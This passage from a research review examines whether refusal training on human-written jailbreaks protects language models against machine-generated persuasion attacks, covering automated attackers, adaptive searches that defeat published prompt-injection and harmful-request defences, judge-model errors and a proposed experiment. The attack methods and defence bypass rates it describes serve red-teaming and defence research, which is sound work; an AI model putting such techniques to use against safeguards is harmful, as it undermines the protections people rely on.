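| Attacker shown a few examples | 0.7% | 82.7% |
| REINFORCE | 0.0% | 55.0% |
| PPO with a novelty bonus | 0.0% | 48.5% |
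| GFlowNet | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| Active Attacks | 0.4% | 0.4% |

A model that resisted every attack from its own training source could still fail against about half of the attacks from another source. The attacker that only saw examples was the least useful for training. Its prompts almost never worked on the original models, so the models had little to learn from them.

Transfer was also one-sided. With Qwen2.5 1.5B as the target, 31.28% of the prompts from Active Attacks worked on the version trained against GFlowNet, but only 0.07% of GFlowNet's worked on the version trained against Active Attacks. The likely reason is that Active Attacks covered more kinds of harm. REINFORCE's attacker mostly repeated one question about getting into a secure network, and GFlowNet's kept generating questions about how to find out where someone lives.

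However, some of the attacks are doubtful. The judge model counted a question about the standard treatment for tetanus as a successful attack, apparently because it asks for specialised advice. A model that learned to refuse such questions would score well on this test but be less useful. Yun and colleagues checked for side effects with six general benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, which are not designed to detect over-refusal. Results for some weaker methods also varied a lot between repeat runs.

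*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with a newer attacker. Training Qwen2.5 1.5B on prompts from Rainbow Teaming reduced the share of the new attacker's prompts that worked from 93% to 83%. After the model was trained on the new attacker's prompts, fewer than 1% of the prompts from each of the nine methods worked.

The number of different attacks did not fully explain how well each training set protected the model. Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker trained by reinforcement learning, found about 75 distinct successful attacks on the original model, compared with about 18 for the older GFlowNet method. Yet the new attacker succeeded 56% of the time against the model trained on Jailbreak-R1's prompts and 23% of the time against the one trained on GFlowNet's. GFlowNet belongs to the same family of methods as the new attacker, so its prompts may have been more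 similar. It also had a much higher success rate than Jailbreak-R1, 94% against 7%, so more of its training prompts exposed a weakness.

All of these attacks are short prompts, mostly questions, so they can't establish how well training on one machine persuader would protect against another. But they do show that training can fail to transfer even when the type of author stays the same. If a model trained on human-written attacks failed against a machine persuader, we couldn't conclude that it failed because its training attacks were human-written until we had also tested it against unfamiliar human attackers.

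### From human attacks to machine persuasion

There is the least evidence on the question at the centre of the dispute, whether training on human-written attacks protects against machine-generated ones. In one discouraging result from Sinha and colleagues, machine imitations of the first round of human attacks fooled their classifier more often after it had trained on that round. The success rate of steered imitation rose from 78% to 88%. This result probably rests on fewer than 80 checked examples, so it may be due to chance. Still, the classifier showed no sign of having become more robust to machine versions of attacks it had trained on.

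The results from chat models are more encouraging. Obidov and colleagues' method stopped nearly all the PAIR prompts they tested with only fifteen human-written attacks, and Wu and colleagues' seven human-designed forms also gave good protection against PAIR. But both studies started with models that already had safety training from their developers, which may have included machine-written attacks.

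Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a base model, but their human-written data came with poor replies. The DAN and WildJailbreak tests also contain different harmful requests, so even with good replies, some of the difference between a 27% success rate on one and 68% on the other could come from what the prompts asked for.

None of these studies trained a model only on human-written attacks and then tested it against new machine persuasion aimed at the same harmful goals. The studies with persuasive machine attackers used finished models whose training data is largely unknown, while those that controlled the training data used single prompts. So none of them directly measures how much protection carries over from human attacks to machine persuasion, and results from the other three combinations of training and test attacks can't substitute for that measurement. A strong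 result in the opposite direction, such as WildJailbreak's protection against DAN, is an especially poor guide, because transfer between two sources can be almost complete in one direction and weak in the other.

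## How measurements can mislead, and an experiment that would settle the question

A machine attacker can have a much higher success rate than a human one even if refusals carry over perfectly from human-written attacks to machine-written ones. The machine may have had more attempts, or adapted its messages to the target while the human-written prompts stayed fixed. The judge model may also have made different mistakes on the two sets of replies.

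### More attempts

If every attempt at a harmful goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, and a study counts a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds. The expected success rate would be 9.6% for a person who tries five times per goal and 86.7% for a program that tries a hundred times, even though the two are equally skilled. Hagendorff and colleagues' success rate of 97.14% comes from a test that allowed 36 conversations for each goal.

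Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some goals are much easier than others. Suppose a model complies in 20% of attempts on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest. The average success rate is still 2%, but five attempts at each goal achieve only 6.7% of the goals, and even a hundred achieve only 10%. Putting an average success rate into the formula therefore overstates what repetition can do. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that earlier work on repeated jailbreaking found that average success approaches 100% along a power law, which is slower than the formula implies. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the exact shape of the curve, but attributes it to the spread in difficulty between prompts. An attacker that learns from each refusal has the opposite effect, because its later attempts are more likely to work than its first.

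Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much the spread of success rates across prompts matters. They gave 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings, which mostly varied how random the replies were, and sampled 49 replies to each prompt under each setting. About 20% of single replies counted as harmful under nearly all the settings, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful reply rose as the replies became more random. Randomness made some prompts less likely to work, but it gave many that would otherwise have failed a small chance of working, which was often enough to produce a harmful reply in 49 tries.

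They also sent 160 plain requests to the smaller model 50 times each, with its replies set to be very random, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that counted as harmful. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues, the best method scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries. The judges differed slightly, and some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Still, much of the success credited to jailbreak methods may come from repeated tries.

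The number of attempts allowed can change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried two attacks on Vicuna 7B. One, which repeatedly reworded the request, achieved 64% of 50 goals with up to 25 replies per goal, while a fixed science-fiction template achieved 32% with one reply. When both were limited to five replies per goal, the template achieved 66% and the rewording attack 16%. The rewording attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of replies was not the only change.

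### Attackers that adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences used extra instructions in the prompt, training on attacks, separate filters, or checks that rely on a secret the attacker doesn't know. Ten are meant to prevent prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to prevent models from complying with requests for harmful content.

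The original tests of these defences mostly used fixed collections of attacks or generic automated methods. Nasr and colleagues instead fitted an attack to each defence. Their attacker proposed a text, saw how the defended system responded, received a score and revised the text. In some tests they also trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, and in others a language model kept reworking the best attempts so far. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the researchers checked the successes by hand.

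The table gives some of their results on prompt injection. The fixed attack is a standard template, and the adaptive search could query the system up to 800 times per scenario.

| Defence | Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (instructions) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign (training) | Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 96% |
| PIGuard (filter) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
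| MELON (secret check) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% |

On harmful requests, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. Circuit Breakers is the approach behind RR, which stopped most single-prompt automated attacks in Li, Han and colleagues' study, but which experienced people broke on about half of the goals. How well the same kind of defence appears to work can therefore depend greatly on how hard the attacker tries.

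These failures had little to do with training on human-written attacks. The developers of MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers had trained their models on program-generated attacks, and adaptive attackers still got through. If people had written the training attacks, it would have been easy to blame the 96% on that. Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures to training on a fixed set of attacks. They point out that in earlier work on image classifiers, only training that kept optimising the attacks gave meaningful robustness, which is an argument for self-play. The search also seemed to succeed without new tactics, since the researchers noticed none that were completely new.

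They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and people beat every challenge. People succeeded on all 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. However, a scenario counted as a human success if any participant solved it, and the search had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

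Nasr and colleagues explain why it is difficult to compare human attackers with automated ones. Contestants range from beginners to experts, so an average understates what a skilled person can do. A program can make far more attempts than a person in the same time, so the comparison favours people if it counts attempts and programs if it ignores them. Contestants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. Whether people beat the machine therefore depended on whether one counted all the contestants together, the best one or a more typical one.

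### What counts as success

In another of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the measured success rate of machine-written persuasion depended heavily on the choice of judge. They had Qwen3 30B write persuasive versions of 50 harmful requests, using five of the techniques from Zeng and colleagues' work, and sent them to three small models. The success rate was 62% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, 52.7% with Qwen3 30B as judge, and 6.7% with a classifier trained on human preferences. Having the same model write and judge the attacks may have biased its verdicts. Without human labels, we can't tell which figure is closest to the truth.

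Some replies comply with a request but are useless. When Nguyen and colleagues translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, the success rate was 96% by the stock-phrase test and 2.7% by Qwen3's test. In 31 of the 50 replies they read, the model had only translated the request back into English.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a scoring method for this problem. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, and the score is

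score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and both ratings run from 0 to 1. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 replies, the stock-phrase test overstated the harm by 0.48 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. PAIR's own judge overstated it by 0.15 and StrongREJECT by only 0.01.

Souly and colleagues also found that many jailbreaks make the target less capable. They tested 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers. But the two most effective methods overall were PAIR and Zeng and colleagues' persuasive prompts, which both use a language model to write ordinary prose. Empty answers therefore probably inflate the results for ciphers and translations much more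 than those for machine persuasion, so they aren't grounds for dismissing the persuasion results.

StrongREJECT still agrees well with human judgments. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods with human labels, and StrongREJECT matched the labels on 89.5% of replies in one dataset and 93.0% in another. The only better method, JADES, breaks each request into smaller questions. On the second dataset, which left out plain refusals, even JADES counted 3.9% of failed attacks as successes. If its errors were independent, twenty failed attacks would produce at least one false success 55% of the time. Extra attempts therefore raise the measured success rate even when none of them works.

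*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in practice, using human labels for 6,642 replies. In one comparison, an attack that can try up to 10,000 variations of a prompt had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false positives. Four judge models did only slightly better than chance on the labelled replies, but another judge had already flagged all the replies as harmful, so the easy cases were missing. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so a majority vote isn't a reliable fix.

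A judge can also favour one side of a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected result as

expected ASR = t × α + f × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the reported rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. The same could happen with human and machine attacks on a single model, because a long persuasive conversation draws different replies from a short prompt.

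Whether a reply with a disclaimer counts as harmful is partly a matter of definition. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial help with significant caveats as harmful. This is clearly right for instructions, since a recipe for poison works just as well with a warning attached. It is less clear for the one-sided essays in Nogueira and colleagues' study, although Claude Opus 4.7 told an attacker that the attacker could delete the warning before using the essay. The most informative approach is to report replies with disclaimers separately, so that readers can apply their own standard.

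### Attackers that refuse

A machine attack can also fail because the attacker never makes it. Nogueira and colleagues used a classifier to check whether each attacker's first message actually asked for the essay. Grok 4.20 always asked, and Opus asked in 83% of its conversations on Holocaust denial. Qwen3.5 397B asked in none of the 29 that the classifier checked, so its failures on this topic say nothing about the targets. (Oddly, it was the attacker in the only conversation of the main experiment that produced such an essay, so it may have made the request in a later message.)

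On race and intelligence, Qwen3.5 397B asked for an essay in 13 of 30 conversations and got seven essays. If all seven came from those 13, it succeeded in 54% of the conversations where it asked, compared with 23% of all 30. Opus asked in all 30 of its conversations and got four essays. Qwen3.5 may therefore have been a much better persuader on this topic than its overall record suggests.

When an attacking model refuses to attack, the target looks safer than it is, especially on the most harmful topics, where a safety-trained attacker is most likely to refuse. Refusals could also make machines look like weaker attackers than people, since hired human testers would presumably carry out the attacks. Researchers can avoid the problem by removing the attacker's safety training first, as Panfilov and colleagues did.

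Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the point more generally. How much a failed attack tells us depends on q₁, the chance that the attack would succeed against an unsafe model, and q₀, the chance that it would succeed against an acceptably safe one. The evidence from one failure, in bits, is

|log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a single failed attack divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. If q₀ is 0.85, the odds fall by only a third. An attacker that never makes the request has a q₁ of zero, so its failures are no evidence that the model is safe. If an attacker with hundreds of attempts breaks every model, however it was trained, its success is little evidence against any particular kind of training.

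Kaur recommends running the same attack on a model known to be unsafe, as a positive control. Kaur also warns against counting each message from an adaptive attacker as a separate trial. Someone who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one campaign. An independent repeat has to start from scratch with a different person or random seed.

### An experiment that would settle the question

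A decisive experiment would start from one base model without safety training, so that nobody has to guess which attacks its developer used. Researchers would train four copies to refuse, using equal numbers of plain requests, human-written attacks, machine-written attacks, or a mixture of the last two. All four training sets would cover the same harmful goals and use refusals of the same quality, because poor replies spoiled the human-written data in Jiang and colleagues' comparison. Each copy would also train on harmless requests in the same styles as its harmful ones. Training results vary by chance, so each version should be trained several times.

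People and machines would first write the training attacks from the same list of persuasion tactics, in the same proportions and with the same number of turns. Any difference between the resulting copies of the model would then come from how people and machines used the tactics, which is one part of the risk gap. In a second version, both could choose their own tactics, which would add the other part, the effect of a different mix.

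New people and a new attacker model would then attack every copy, pursuing the same harmful goals, none of which appeared in training. Both would see the target's replies, could revise their approach, and would have the same limits on turns and attempts. The attacker model must not refuse to make the requests. It should also differ from the model that wrote the training attacks, because a target that resists one machine attacker may still fail against another. As a positive control, both kinds of attacker would first try a copy with no refusal training.

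Neither the human attackers nor the judges should know which copy is being tested. People would check a random sample of the judge model's verdicts for each copy and each type of attacker, to see whether its errors favour any of them. The experiment would also measure over-refusal, using harmless requests that come with persuasive but honest reasons, and report it beside the attack success rate. Otherwise, a copy that had learned to refuse any request that came with an argument would appear to be the best protected.

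To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 15% at the 5% significance level, the experiment needs about 690 independent attack campaigns for each pairing of a trained copy with a type of attacker. Four copies and two types of attacker make eight pairings, or 5,520 campaigns, half of them run by people. At half an hour each, the human campaigns would take 1,380 hours, which a large developer could easily fund.

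Several things could raise the number of campaigns required. If groups of ten campaigns share a goal and their results have a correlation of 0.1, the correction Kaur describes multiplies the requirement by 1.9, to about 1,310 per cell. Testing whether a training set helps more against people than against machines takes about twice as many campaigns as a simple comparison, for a difference of the same size. Small improvements are also very hard to detect if attacks rarely succeed. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a 1% success rate from a 0.5% one takes about 3,700 prompts per group, even with a more lenient one-sided test. A moderately robust model would therefore be a better subject than the most robust one available.

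The three views predict different results.

| Change in training | Attacker | If refusals don't carry over | If refusals carry over | If machine attacks are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written attacks instead of plain requests | People | Large improvement | Large improvement | Large improvement |
| Human-written attacks instead of plain requests | Machine | Little or none | About as large as against people | Some improvement |
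| Machine-written attacks instead of human-written ones | Machine | Small, because the attacker finds new arguments | Little difference | Clear improvement |

Suppose the copy trained on plain requests fails against 60% of campaigns, whether run by people or by the machine, and the copy trained on human-written attacks fails against 15% of the campaigns run by people. If this second copy also fails against about 15% of the machine's campaigns, the optimists are right. If it fails against 55%, the pessimists are right, at least for models of this kind. A rate of 30% would favour training on machine-written attacks, provided that the copy trained on them did clearly better without refusing more harmless requests. The mixed copy would show whether adding human-written attacks to machine-written ones still helps.

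Some results would undermine the framing all three views share. If the copy trained on human-written attacks also failed against new human attackers, the problem would be unfamiliar attacks in general, not machine authorship. If people and machines did equally well against every copy when given the same number of attempts, the machines' apparent advantage would have come mostly from making more attempts.

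A single round of testing can't show whether developers have to keep training as attackers improve. The researchers would have to repeat the test with a stronger attacker, retrain the copies on its successful attacks, and test them again. Supporters of training on machine-generated attacks would expect the protection to weaken against the stronger attacker and recover after retraining. Optimists would expect it to weaken much less, and pessimists would expect the next attacker to undo any recovery.
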